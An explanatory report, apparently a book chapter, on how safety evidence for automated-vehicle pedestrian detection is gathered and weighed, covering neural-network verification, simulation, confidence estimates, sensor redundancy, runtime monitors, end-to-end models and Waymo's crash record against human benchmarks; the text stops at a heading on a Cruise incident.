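A network with a single input shows how this works. Let x be the brightness of a pixel, which may vary between 0.4 and 0.6, and let the network compute max(0, 2x − 1) + max(0, 1 − 2x). The rule is that the output must stay below 0.3. Both 2x − 1 and 1 − 2x lie between −0.2 and 0.2, so each term is at most 0.2 and the sum is at most 0.4. This bound is too loose to prove the rule, because the two terms cannot both be large at once. The tool therefore splits the range at 0.5. In each half one term is always zero, so the output is at most 0.2 and the rule holds for every brightness in the range. Real networks contain many thousands of such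 terms, and in the worst case each additional term doubles the number of pieces to check.

Researchers compare their verification tools in a yearly competition. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists networks of very different sizes. One for avoiding aircraft collisions has 13,000 weights and five inputs, and those for recognising traffic signs have up to 1.7 million weights. The largest, an image classifier, has 138 million weights, more than many pedestrian detectors have. But only 18 of the 3,618 problems involved it, and a network's inclusion does not mean that any tool could prove the property being checked.

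The competition includes a much smaller version of YOLO, a popular family of object detectors. Its images measure 52 by 52 pixels, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. A full HD camera image has about 770 times as many pixels. The property to be proved is also modest, requiring only that at least one of the detector's boxes still finds the object under a limited amount of noise. A proof would not rule out false boxes, and it would apply only to the image tested.

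Another benchmark tests a property closer to one that would be useful on the road. A generator network takes a distance and a few other numbers and produces a camera image of a vehicle that far ahead. The tool analyses the generator together with a second network that evaluates the image. A proof can then cover a range of distances instead of pixel noise, but only for images that the generator can produce.

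*LipSSD* describes formal verification of object detectors as limited in scope and not yet applicable to large detection models. It also mentions median smoothing, a statistical alternative that guarantees stable boxes and labels under a bounded amount of noise. These limits may change quickly, as two researchers at Stony Brook University built the runner-up in the 2026 competition in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code. Even if formal verification could handle larger networks, it could not prove that a detector finds every pedestrian, because nobody can write "every pedestrian" as a mathematical set of images. For now, the shuttle team could use formal verification on small networks with few inputs, but should not base its claim about pedestrian recall on it.

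### What explanation methods add

The most common explanation methods produce a heat map of the pixels that most influenced a detection. These maps are useful for choosing further tests. For example, if the map highlights the zebra crossing instead of the person on it, the detector may have learned to associate people with crossings, and the team should test it on people who cross elsewhere.

These maps are much weaker as evidence that a detector is sound. An engineer can inspect only a small share of the images, and a map centred on one person does not show that the detector will find the next person. Some maps mostly trace the edges in the image. The team can check for this by replacing the network's weights with random numbers. If the map hardly changes, it did not depend on what the network had learned.

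### Testing the simulator

Hoss and colleagues consider real-world tests pivotal for perception, because sensors interact with their surroundings in complex ways that are hard to reproduce. A team that wants to rely on simulation therefore has to test the simulator first, usually by recreating scenes that it has also recorded on the road. It can compare the two at several points:

- In the sensor data, it can check whether a wet coat returns as many lidar points in the simulator as in reality.
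- In the detector's output, it can check whether the same people go missing, for the same number of frames.
- In the vehicle's behaviour, it can check whether the shuttle starts braking at the same moment.

The purpose of the simulation determines which comparison matters most. To test the planning software, a simulator can skip the images and supply a list of objects with realistic errors. Those errors need to match the real detector's in pattern as well as rate. If the real detector misses a person for five frames in a row and the simulated one misses them in single frames at random, the simulated shuttle will brake earlier than the real one. Testing the detector itself requires simulated images that cause the same failures as real ones, which is much harder.

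Under the UN's guidelines on validating automated driving, a simulation's "credibility" depends on five properties. Capability is what the simulation can model and the risks of using it. Accuracy is how well it reproduces real data, and correctness is whether its data and algorithms are sound. Usability covers how its operators are trained and how its use is managed. Fitness for purpose is whether it suits the particular ODD and assessment. A simulator could be credible for testing how the shuttle brakes but not for testing how well its camera works in low sun. The guidelines give no general figure for sufficient accuracy, so the manufacturer has to propose and justify one.

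### KI Absicherung and the search for agreed tests

Burton, Habli and Hawkins (2019) proposed a framework for weighing performance evidence and applied it to pedestrian recognition. They noted that there was no consensus on suitable verification measures. The German project KI Absicherung (roughly, "safeguarding AI") worked on the same problem from 2019 to 2022 with carmakers, suppliers and research institutes, using pedestrian detection in camera images as its example.

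The partners generated labeled synthetic street scenes and could vary factors such as lighting or how much of a person was hidden. They catalogued known weaknesses of neural networks, developed metrics and countermeasures for them, and arranged the resulting evidence in a structured safety argument. The project produced neither a certified detector nor a general pass mark. Its work supports the view that no single test is convincing by itself, and that safety engineers and network developers need to agree early on which claim each test will provide evidence for.

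In 2024, Herd and colleagues still saw no consensus in industry or research on which test methods are enough. Some later work addresses the narrower question of how much confidence a team may have in a test result.

### How certain is 99.5%?

*Uncertainty-Aware Evaluation of Quantitative ML Safety Requirements* (Burton, Herd and Zacchi, 2024) offers a method for answering such questions. The numbers in the following example are invented. The shuttle's detector passes 39,800 of 40,000 tests, or 99.5%, but auditors find some wrong labels, and the team is unsure how well the data represent conditions on the road. The target is the per-frame recall of about 97.8% that the pedestrian budget required when misses were independent.

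The naive calculation assumes that the tests are completely reliable. The standard error is √(0.995 × 0.005 / 40,000), or about 0.035 percentage points, so the 95% interval runs from 99.43% to 99.57% and the detector passes easily. The calculation also assumes that the 40,000 tests are independent. If the data showed 4,000 people in ten nearly identical frames each, the interval would be about three times as wide.

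The interval leaves out every reason to doubt the tests themselves. Burton and Herd (2023), in *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning*, sort such reasons into three layers: the network, the data, and the description of the environment and task. Subjective logic is a way to include them in the calculation. It divides an opinion about a claim into belief b, disbelief d and uncertainty u, which add up to 1. After r passes and s failures,

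b = r/(r + s + 2), d = s/(r + s + 2), u = 2/(r + s + 2).

The constant 2 keeps uncertainty high when there is little evidence. For the detector, belief (b) is 0.99495, disbelief (d) is 0.00500 and uncertainty (u) is 0.00005. The best estimate is b plus a fraction of u. This fraction is called the base rate and is usually one half.

Suppose auditors check 1,000 labels and find three wrong. Belief in the labels is then 997/1,002, or 0.995. The team also draws 198 random scenes from fresh recordings of the route and finds a comparable scene in the test data for each, so belief in representativeness is 198/200, or 0.99. Subjective logic discounts the test result by multiplying its belief and disbelief by both numbers and adding the amount removed to its uncertainty. This gives b = 0.9801, d = 0.0049 and u = 0.0150, and the estimate is 0.9801 + 0.0075 = 98.76%.

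The estimate is still above the target, but its uncertainty is 0.0150, the same as after about 131 fully trusted tests. The team calculates an interval by converting the opinion into a beta distribution, which is a probability curve for the true recall. The lower end of the 95% interval is 96.3%, so the team cannot claim to have met the target.

| Change to the evidence | Estimate | Lower end of the interval |
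|---|---|---|
| None | 98.76% | 96.3% |
| 400,000 tests with the same pass rate | 98.76% | 96.3% |
| 10,000 labels audited, 30 of them wrong | 98.85% | 96.6% |
| A second, independent test campaign with the same results | 99.13% | 97.7% |
| 10,000 labels audited as above, and 998 scenes checked without finding a gap | 99.24% | 98.2% |

Running ten times as many tests does not help, because the doubt is about the data and not the sample size. The larger audit and the 800 extra scene checks are together enough to restore support for the claim, probably for much less money. The second campaign falls just short, and it helps only if it is independent of the first. *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (Herd, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) describes how to combine evidence in such cases, by accumulating it if the sources are independent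 and averaging it if they are not. If both campaigns had the same labelers and the same gaps in the data, averaging two identical results would leave the lower end at 96.3%.

In *Can you trust your ML metrics?*, Herd and Burton (2024) applied the discounting to a network they had trained to recognise traffic signs. The network found 470 of 480 construction signs, a recall of 98%. Allowing for the small sample alone lowered the cautious value to 95.6%. Allowing for calibration, meaning how well the network's stated confidence matches its accuracy, lowered it to 94%. They then varied how much of the specified conditions the dataset covered. The lower end of the interval was 91% at 99% coverage and 70% at 90% coverage.

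These numbers are less exact than they look. Herd and Burton concede that further empirical work has to show how well the method captures the real statistical uncertainty. Discounting treats every wrong label as a general reason for distrust, although some wrong labels hide misses and others record misses that didn't happen. The result also depends on the base rate. With a base rate of 0.9 instead of 0.5, the detector's estimate would be 99.36% and the lower end about 97.5%, still just below the target. An assessor should therefore ask for the inputs as well as the result, and find out which inputs would have to change to reverse the verdict.

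## Using redundancy and runtime checks to limit what perception must prove

If the shuttle team cannot show that its detector meets the recall target, it can also change the vehicle so that safety depends less on the detector. It could add sensors that find people the camera misses, a simple layer that brakes when the main software does not, or a monitor that stops the shuttle when perception becomes unreliable. Each helps only if it keeps working when the detector fails.

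### The arithmetic of voting

Suppose a vehicle has a camera, a lidar and a radar, each with its own detection software. Each of these channels fails to find a pedestrian in time once in 10,000 demands, a demand being an encounter in which the vehicle has to brake. The vehicle brakes if at least two of the three channels report the pedestrian, so a miss takes two failures. There are three possible pairs of channels, and if they fail independently the probability of a miss is about

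3 × (1/10,000)² = 3 in 100 million.

If 1% of each channel's failures come from a cause that disables all three at once, such as thick spray behind a lorry, these common-cause failures would happen once in a million demands. That is 33 times as often as independent double failures. Making each channel ten times more reliable against independent faults would hardly reduce the total failure rate.

The voting rule also affects how often the vehicle brakes unnecessarily. In the table, each channel falsely reports a pedestrian once in 10,000 checks, independently of the others.

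| Channels needed to trigger braking | Missed pedestrians, all failures independent | Missed pedestrians, 1% of failures shared | False braking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one | 1 in 1 trillion | 1 in 1 million | 3 in 10,000 |
| Any two | 3 in 100 million | 1 in 1 million | 3 in 100 million |
| All three | 3 in 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 trillion |

Once 1% of failures are shared, braking on a single report prevents hardly any more misses than requiring two, but causes 10,000 times as many false alarms.

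### How often sensors and networks fail together

*MTBF Model for AVs* (2022) notes that steering and braking typically rely on duplicated hardware. Two sound brake circuits seldom fail at the same moment. Duplicating a neural network gives no comparable protection, because two copies that receive the same image make the same mistake. Redundant perception channels therefore have to differ, which raises the question of how much difference is enough.

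For two channels that each fail with a small probability p, the probability that both fail is about ρp + p², where ρ is the correlation between their failures (0 if they are independent, 1 if they always coincide). If p is 1 in 10,000, a correlation of 0.01 makes joint failure about 100 times as likely as it would be if the channels were independent. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021) measured much higher correlations in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*. Pairs of networks that classified handwritten letters or small colour photographs had correlations of 0.57 to 0.74. Changing the architecture or the starting weights made almost no difference, while training on separate data lowered the correlation somewhat. The correlation was lower, at about 0.25, for networks that saw a three-dimensional digit from different angles. A training penalty for shared mistakes also brought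 the correlation for letters below 0.3, but at its strongest it cut average accuracy from 91% to about 72%.

Those were toy tasks. Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, ran a camera detector and a lidar detector over the same street scenes and recorded which of 187,544 labeled objects each one found. From their counts, we can compare the number of objects both detectors missed with the number expected if their misses were independent.

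| Distance | Camera misses | Lidar misses | Both miss, if independent | Both miss, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10 m | 18.7% | 15.6% | 2.9% | 5.2% |
| 10 to 30 m | 42.5% | 31.0% | 13.2% | 19.7% |
| 30 to 50 m | 62.1% | 42.9% | 26.6% | 35.2% |
| Over 50 m | 77.1% | 62.1% | 47.9% | 58.3% |

The miss rates are high because these are research detectors and because a badly placed box counts as a miss, so the comparison between the last two columns is more useful. Under 10 metres, joint misses are nearly twice as common as they would be if the misses were independent, a correlation of about 0.16. This is lower than in most of the toy experiments but still 16 times the 0.01 in the example above. Some of the correlation is probably unavoidable, since a child behind a parked van is hidden from both sensors.

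The sensors have partly different weaknesses. *Methodology for an Analysis of Influencing Factors on 3D Object Detection Performance* (2024) found that distance affects camera detection of pedestrians more, while the pedestrian's speed affects lidar detection more. Adding radar may not help much with pedestrians who stand still, because radar and lidar algorithms can both struggle to separate stationary objects from the background, as Werling and colleagues point out.

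Redundancy also misses some faults that don't affect what any sensor can detect. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) lists frozen or delayed frames, which corrupt the data before the software combines it, and calibration errors, which shift one sensor's view relative to the others while every sensor still appears healthy. A vote between one correct position and two shifted ones would select a wrong position.

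### BMW's framework, step by step

Werling and colleagues built redundancy into the whole development process for BMW's traffic-jam system. In one example, a vehicle is stopped partly in the lane, and they allowed one failure in 2 million such cases, though the numbers are only illustrative.

1. The engineers design three channels, based on radar, camera and lidar, and train them on separate datasets. Each channel tracks objects and checks whether the car is keeping a safe distance. If two request emergency braking, the car brakes.
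2. They identify every quantity whose performance is uncertain, such as the distance at which each sensor first locates the obstacle accurately enough.
3. They run experiments to find out what influences those quantities. In the example, 100 runs that changed one factor at a time failed to show that the obstacle's orientation mattered. A design with 96 runs, covering all 16 combinations of four factors, revealed the effect and showed that it depended on the car's speed.
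4. They connect the quantities in a Bayesian network, a diagram of what depends on what, with a probability distribution at each point. Rain, for instance, shortens detection distances and also lengthens braking distances, so treating the two as unrelated would understate the risk.
5. They simulate many random variations of the scenario. In the example, 100,000 variations gave 1.12 severe or fatal injuries per million hours, more than seven times the human rate for all scenarios together.
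6. They look for the main source of the risk and change the design. Here it was speed, so they limited how much faster the car may drive than traffic in the next lane. They then repeat the analysis until the total is acceptable, and keep monitoring the fleet after release.

The simulation in step 5 is the most valuable part because it can expose a poor design before anyone has driven it for thousands of hours, but it can only include dependencies that somebody has thought of.

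#### A simple check around a complex planner

In normal driving, a "comfort channel" plans the car's path from all the sensors combined. It is not safety-critical, because the three simple channels override it if it does not react enough. Their rule sets the safe distance to a stationary obstacle at v²/(2a) + vT plus a margin, where v is the speed, a the braking deceleration and T the reaction delay. At 60 km/h, with braking at 7 metres per second squared, a delay of half a second and a margin of 1 metre, that distance is about 29 metres.

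Each channel requests braking at the safe distance, here 29 metres, or on detection if it detects the obstacle later. The vote selects the middle of the three request distances. If the sensors detect the obstacle at 50, 40 and 12 metres, the requests come at 29, 29 and 12 metres, and the car stops in time. If they detect it at 50, 15 and 12 metres, the car reacts at 15 metres. After the delay and a control error of 1 metre, it has less than 6 metres left for braking and hits the obstacle at about 51 km/h.

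The voter and the distance check are ordinary code, so the usual software assurance methods, including code coverage, apply to them. The planner can then be as complex as its developers like. But the check also relies on perception, so developers must prove the safety of the three detection channels instead of the planner, and the check offers no protection against an obstacle that two of the channels miss.

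*Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) quantifies the interaction between perception and planning. In one experiment, the planner mishandles 1 in 1,000 hazards after a perception failure and 1 in a million otherwise. With these rates, perception failures cause most of the accidents only if perception fails on more than 1 hazard in 1,000. The modellers chose both rates as inputs, and the 1 in 1,000 rate looks optimistic for a missed pedestrian, because a planner can hardly avoid someone it has no information about.

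Redundancy also does not always allow lower integrity levels under ISO 26262. The standard lets engineers split an ASIL D requirement between two ASIL B elements if these are sufficiently independent and each meets the original requirement alone. A detector that sometimes misses people does not meet the requirement alone, so Werling and colleagues keep every channel at its original integrity level.

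#### Does redundancy cut the test data by a factor of 100?

Werling and colleagues illustrate the saving with the three sensors that missed a pedestrian zero, one and two times in 1,000 encounters. Under two-out-of-three voting, the estimated probabilities combine to

(1 × 2 + 1 × 3 + 2 × 3)/1002² ≈ 1.1 in 100,000.

Testing the complete system from the outside would take about 100,000 successful stops to reach the same estimate, so the design reduces the data needed by a factor of about 100. In theory, three sensors that missed nobody in 10,000 encounters would reduce it by a factor of more than 3,000.

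The saving comes from assuming independence, not from the data. Even if no two sensors failed together in the 1,000 encounters, that alone would show, with 95% confidence, only that joint failures are rarer than 3 in 1,000, a limit about 270 times the calculated rate. A shared cause that struck once in 100,000 encounters would almost double the true rate, and the test would very probably miss it.

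With the correlation of 0.16 from the street scenes, the combined failure rate would be between 1 in 1,100 and 1 in 2,200. A direct test with one or two thousand encounters could have demonstrated that rate, so almost none of the factor of 100 would remain. Nobody knows whether a correlation measured on detectors that miss more than 15% of objects also holds for sensors that miss one pedestrian in 1,000. The correlation could be lower if better sensors eliminate the shared mistakes first, or higher if the hardest cases are hard for every sensor.

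Werling and colleagues assume independence only "in this first analysis" and later model the shared causes they can identify. They mention standard models for the remaining dependence, but say the parameters are hard to estimate because failures are rare. Gottschalk and colleagues calculate that proving the correlation is low enough takes about as much data as testing the complete system directly. A safety case that relies on the factor of 100 should therefore give physical reasons for independence, test the channels together under every shared condition the team can think of, and show how the result changes if 1% of failures are shared.

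### Monitors that watch perception while the vehicle drives

A runtime monitor checks during the drive whether perception can still be trusted. If it raises an alarm, the vehicle can slow down, ask a driver to take over, or carry out a minimal risk manoeuvre, usually a controlled stop. There are four common kinds of check.

**Unfamiliar inputs.** Many monitors measure how far an image differs from the training data. This is an imperfect guide to failure, because a detector can handle an unusual image and miss a person in an ordinary one. In *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026) trained a monitor to predict missed people directly. It compares the detector's internal data with a description of the same image from a large general-purpose vision network, and treats a mismatch as a warning. The table shows the share of people the detector found in the images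 each monitor accepted, with every monitor set to a 5% false-alarm rate on ordinary photographs.

| Monitor | Ordinary photographs | Rain, snow and fog | Average of six unfamiliar image types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three standard checks for unfamiliar inputs | 65.1% to 65.5% | 67.3% to 68.3% | 29.8% to 32.8% |
| Monitor trained on missed people | 84.5% | 71.4% | 34.2% |

Without any monitor, recall on the ordinary photographs was 64.3%, so the standard checks added about one percentage point. The new monitor added 20 points, but the detector still missed more than 15% of the people in the images it accepted. Its advantage nearly disappeared in bad weather, when a vehicle needs it most. The images are general photographs, and most of the unfamiliar types, such as cartoons and tattoos, never appear on a road. Recall in accepted images can also overrate a monitor that rejects every crowded scene,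 because a shuttle using it would have excellent recall but would stop wherever there were people.

**Uncertainty estimates.** A team can train several networks for the same task and treat disagreement between them as a sign of uncertainty. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* did this with four lidar detectors. It reports that the method starts from the first network's bounding boxes, so a car that this network misses gets no uncertainty estimate even if the other three detect it. The estimates can help the planner decide how far to trust a detection, but they are much less useful for catching missed objects.

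**Plausibility checks.** Software can compare outputs that should agree, such as estimates of the vehicle's movement from its cameras and its lidar. Antonante and colleagues use a theorem from computer engineering to calculate how many faults such comparisons can identify. To identify t faulty modules for certain, the system needs at least 2t + 1 modules, and at least t others must check each one. Five modules are enough in number to identify two faults, but if each checks only its neighbour in a ring, they can identify only one. The comparisons can also miss faults when several modules are wrong in the same way. A simple monitor can detect only some of a complex channel's errors, so *Fault-Tolerant Perception for Automated Driving* (2021) concentrates on critical errors in position and speed. It uses a position error of about 1 metre, half a lane's width, as one benchmark.

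**Leaving the ODD.** The vehicle can also monitor driving conditions instead of the network. The traffic-jam system in Werling and colleagues' example requires the driver to take over in rain, before construction sites and when the jam clears. If the driver does not respond, the car stops in its lane. A rule about rain is easier to test than a claim about a network's internal data, provided the team has measured how much rain the detector tolerates. Whatever made the stop necessary can also impair it. On a slippery road, for example, a car that has lost steering control may not be able to brake properly either.

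#### What each kind of error costs

If a monitor misses a perception failure, the vehicle keeps driving without responding to it. If perception fails dangerously once in 10,000 demands and the monitor catches 80% of those failures in time, the rate of dangerous failures not caught in time falls to 1 in 50,000 demands, a fivefold improvement. For a hundredfold improvement, the monitor would have to catch 99%.

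False alarms reduce availability and are dangerous when they make the vehicle stop in front of other traffic. At ten images a second, a false-alarm rate of 5% means one alarm every two seconds on average. A vehicle could not stop for every alarm, so the software has to wait for evidence from several images, which takes time.

*Adaptive Multi-Mode Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) treats this as a trade-off between the delay in detecting a change and the average time between false alarms. In the standard theory, the delay grows with the logarithm of the time between false alarms. For example, a detector might receive ten images a second, with each abnormal image adding 0.5 units of evidence (measured as a log-likelihood ratio). With one false alarm an hour (every 36,000 images), the delay is about ln(36,000)/0.5 = 21 images, or 2.1 seconds.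 With one every 1,000 hours, it is 3.5 seconds. Making false alarms a thousand times rarer adds only 1.4 seconds, but at 20 km/h the shuttle covers nearly 8 metres in that time, about its whole stopping distance. Real delays would be longer because successive images resemble one another.

This kind of monitor suits conditions that develop over seconds or minutes, such as fog or a lens getting dirty, but it is too slow to help when a child runs out from behind a van.

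### End-to-end driving models

All these designs need perception to produce something they can check, such as a list of objects with positions. An end-to-end model may provide no such list, because it turns sensor data directly into a driving path. Tesla announced in 2024 that a single network trained on video had replaced more than 300,000 lines of hand-written code for city driving in its driver-assistance software. The British company Wayve has worked on end-to-end learning since it was founded in 2017. In 2024, Waymo's researchers published EMMA, an experimental model that can produce both a path and a list of objects.

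The approach has the advantage of losing no information between separate modules. A model without labels could not have failed exactly as Uber's software did in Tempe, which erased a woman's tracking history when it changed her label. However, investigators would have had no labels or predicted paths to examine after a crash.

If a model never reports pedestrians, assessors cannot set a recall target for detecting them or test detection separately from the rest of the driving. Voting between models is also difficult, because two good models may disagree without either being wrong. If one steers left around an obstacle and the other steers right, both paths are safe, but their average leads straight into the obstacle. Gottschalk and colleagues observe that a single network combining all the sensors can only be tested directly, without the reduction in testing that redundancy might allow. Their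 reasoning applies even more strongly when the network also does the planning.

Developers instead offer evidence about driving as a whole. Tesla publishes the average distance between crashes with its software engaged, but a human was supervising those cars, so the figures reflect the driver and the software together. Wayve has developed models that generate artificial driving video for testing, and this video needs the same validation against real scenes as any other simulation.

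Models such as EMMA partly solve this problem because they can also output a list of objects, on which testers can measure recall. But the list may include pedestrians who had no effect on the path and omit others who did. The list therefore supports a safety claim only if the team can show that the path depends on it.

A more convincing option is to use the end-to-end model in place of BMW's comfort channel and surround it with separate detection channels and a simple distance check. The safety case would then rest mainly on the detection channels, for which recall, voting and testing still make sense. The check would have to cover more than obstacles, though, since keeping a safe distance does not stop a car from running a red light. This design would also lose part of the cost advantage of having one model do everything.

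According to GlobalAutoRegs, the UN working group's May 2026 draft covers end-to-end systems as a driving function alongside perception, planning and motion control. The draft does not settle what evidence should replace the missing perception results, so an approval authority would still have to decide whether a good driving record is enough without any measurement of what the model detects.

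## Collecting evidence on the road and keeping it valid after updates

An authority that has to judge a vehicle mainly by its driving record needs to know how the developer built up that record. Developers usually collect road evidence in four stages, and careful ones return to the early stages whenever the software changes substantially.

| Stage | What controls the vehicle | What it can show | What it leaves open |
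|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised testing | The new system, with a trained person ready to take over | Frequent faults, and situations missing from the team's list | What would have happened without the person |
| Silent running | A human or the released software, while new software processes the same sensor data | What the new software detects on real roads | How traffic would have responded to its driving |
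| Limited driverless service | The system alone, in a few districts or at certain hours | Whether the operation works without a driver, including its remote staff | Rates of rare harm |
| Wider service | The system alone, over a large area | Injury rates compared with those of human drivers | Which component deserves the credit |

The number of takeovers in supervised testing is a poor measure of safety because a nervous supervisor takes over more often than a relaxed one. Engineers therefore simulate what the vehicle would have done without the takeover, but the reliability of the result depends on how accurate the simulator is.

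Silent running, also called shadow mode, lets a team compare two detectors by reviewing only the cases where they disagree. Suppose the shuttle's old and new detectors process images of the same 100,000 pedestrians and disagree about 600 of them. Reviewers check those 600 and find that the new detector detected 400 people the old one missed, but missed 200 the old one detected. Recall has risen by 0.2 percentage points. But if 150 of the 200 newly missed people use wheelchairs, the team should not release the new version. The team also cannot tell from this comparison how many people both detectors missed.

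### Waymo's crash rates and the human benchmark

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, publishes by far the most detailed record of driverless operation. Its vehicles had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo (2026) reported a total of just over 220 million miles through the end of March, so the fleet added about 50 million miles in the following quarter.

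| Crashes involving | Expected at the average human rate | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| An airbag in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| An injured pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% | 84% to 97% |
| An injured cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% | 74% to 94% |

Some of the counts are calculated from the published percentages. The intervals come from a Poisson calculation on Waymo's counts that treats the human rate as exactly known. Human drivers cover billions of miles in these cities, so chance adds little uncertainty to that rate, but the intervals don't account for any error in how Waymo constructed the benchmark.

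Waymo's analysts started with police-reported crashes and total mileage for passenger vehicles in the same counties, excluding freeways. They gave more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo drives most. They also raised the human injury crash rate, because an estimated 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police. Without this correction, the human benchmark would fall from 3.77 to about 2.56 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's reduction in injury crashes would fall from 82% to 74%.

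The analysts count crashed vehicles instead of crashes. A collision between two human drivers adds two vehicles to the human count, while a collision between a Waymo car and a human driver adds only one to Waymo's. Comparing Waymo's vehicle rate with a human crash rate therefore makes Waymo look nearly twice as bad relative to human drivers as it is. In the United States in 2022, human drivers had 3.3 crashed vehicles and 1.9 crashes per million miles.

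Waymo's own researchers developed the method in peer-reviewed papers, including *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025). The company publishes the data so that others can repeat the calculation.

#### An independent check

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, used a different method. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the descriptions of 977 incidents that companies had reported to the federal government from mid-2021 to 2024, and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. That left 64 crashes in about 50 million driverless Waymo miles, a rate 68% lower than that of human drivers (95% interval: 60% to 75%). The rate of injury crashes was 81% lower.

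Both analyses find that Waymo's vehicles have a lower injury crash rate than human drivers, but they use different human benchmarks. For San Francisco, Waymo uses 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues at IIHS use 1.27. The correction for unreported crashes explains only a small part of the gap. Much of the rest probably comes from geography, because the IIHS benchmark covers the wider urban area while Waymo's gives more weight to busy districts. Waymo's rate of 0.67 is still 47% below the lower benchmark, so the finding holds under either one, though the size of the improvement is uncertain.

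The IIHS study provides little evidence about detecting people because only one of its 64 crashes involved a pedestrian and three involved cyclists. For cyclists, the interval runs from 62% fewer crashes than human drivers to 3.7 times as many. The evidence of a large improvement for people outside cars therefore comes mainly from Waymo's analysis.

Teoh and colleagues also found that 31 of the 64 cars were empty, so there were fewer people to injure. Waymo replies that it counts injuries to anyone in the crash, and that airbags also deploy in empty cars. Since the reduction in airbag crashes is about as large as the reduction in injuries, empty cars can't explain most of the result.

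#### Critics and replies

Zipper (2026), in *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*, added that cities have many better ways to prevent fatal crashes even if the technology proves safer. The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* answered that Waymo's rate of serious injuries per mile was about a tenth of the human rate. The reply is more convincing for Waymo in its present cities, particularly since the IIHS study. We still don't know whether other companies' robotaxis are safer than human drivers, because those companies publish little or no mileage. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) avoids the need for mileage by comparing the mix of crash types across every company that reports, but this method can't measure crash rates.

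The group Impact NYC claimed that Waymo has a significantly higher rate of serious crashes than New York's taxis and other for-hire cars, but Miller (2026) rejects the claim. There is good reason to doubt it, because Waymo's published driverless miles come from other cities and location alone can change the rate nearly fourfold. Waymo's human benchmark for serious crashes ranges from 0.10 per million miles in Phoenix to 0.39 in San Francisco.

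Streetsblog USA (2026) accepted the IIHS result but called the human standard far too low. This objection matters most for approval, because UN and British rules refer to a careful driver, not an average one. Waymo uses a model of an attentive, unimpaired driver in simulation, but it cannot turn the model into a crash rate because nobody knows how many miles people drive in that condition. If careful drivers had half the average injury rate, Waymo's rate would still be 64% below theirs, but the figure of half is a guess.

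The choice of standard affects how a crash is judged. For example, NHTSA (2026) is investigating a Waymo car that hit a child near a Santa Monica school on 23 January 2026, causing minor injuries. The child ran out from behind a double-parked SUV during drop-off, with other children and a crossing guard nearby. This counts as one injury crash in the statistics, but an assessor applying a careful-driver standard would ask whether the car should have been going more slowly before the child appeared.

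### Why fatal crashes are still hard to judge

Human drivers in the IIHS study were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or one per 45 million miles. Waymo had none in its 50 million miles, but a fleet with the human rate would have had a one-in-three chance of the same result.

At the human rate, a fleet driving 271.3 million miles would be involved in six fatal crashes on average. Waymo could show a lower rate with 95% confidence only if it had been involved in no more than one, because a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have two or fewer about 6% of the time. The count also includes crashes that no automated system could prevent, such as a speeding driver hitting a robotaxi waiting at a red light.

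Waymo says it hasn't driven enough miles for a statistically significant result on deaths alone, so it reports deaths together with serious injuries. If its true fatal crash rate were half the human one, it would need roughly 900 million miles for a four-in-five chance of showing any improvement. At 50 million miles a quarter, it would reach that total in another three years, or sooner if its fleet grows.

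Waymo gathered indirect evidence of safety by simulating its software in reconstructions of fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona. The software avoided every crash in the role of the driver who started the crash, and 82% of crashes in the role of the other driver. Such results are reliable only if the simulated sensors fail to detect people in the same conditions as real ones.

### What a fleet record says about one detector, city or version

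A crash rate measures the whole operation. Suppose a Waymo car meets a pedestrian in a critical position once per 1,000 km, as assumed earlier for the pedestrian budget. The fleet's mileage then includes about 437,000 such encounters, of which seven, or 1 in 62,000, led to an injury. Even if all seven happened because the car failed to detect someone, the camera's miss rate would remain unknown. If the other sensors caught 999 of every 1,000 people the camera missed, the camera could be missing one person in 62. A manufacturer that bought only the camera software therefore could not rely on the fleet's record.

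There is also little evidence from new places. Waymo's table shows 100% fewer serious crashes in Atlanta, but average human drivers would be expected to have only about two over the same 8.6 million miles, and would have none 15% of the time. None of the five cities gets much snow, so the total is weak evidence for the safety of a launch in Minneapolis. Teoh and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to future locations or to other companies.

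Insurers handle a similar problem with credibility weighting, in which an area's own claims data gradually replace data from elsewhere. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) applies the idea to vehicles that move into new conditions. In its simplest form, local experience gets a weight of n/(n + k), where n is the local mileage and k reflects how much areas differ. If k were 20 million miles, Atlanta's record would count for 30% of the estimate and the other cities' records for 70%. Choosing k is difficult because it must be set before anyone knows how different the new city will be.

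Software versions raise the same difficulty. Waymo pools all its releases because dividing the miles would weaken the statistics. At the fleet's average rate, a version that drove 40 million miles would have about 27 injury crashes. A version with a 20% higher rate would have about 32, but a difference of five often arises by chance. Crash counts would therefore reveal a far more dangerous release but not a moderately worse one.

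### What the road revealed

#### Cruise and the woman under the car

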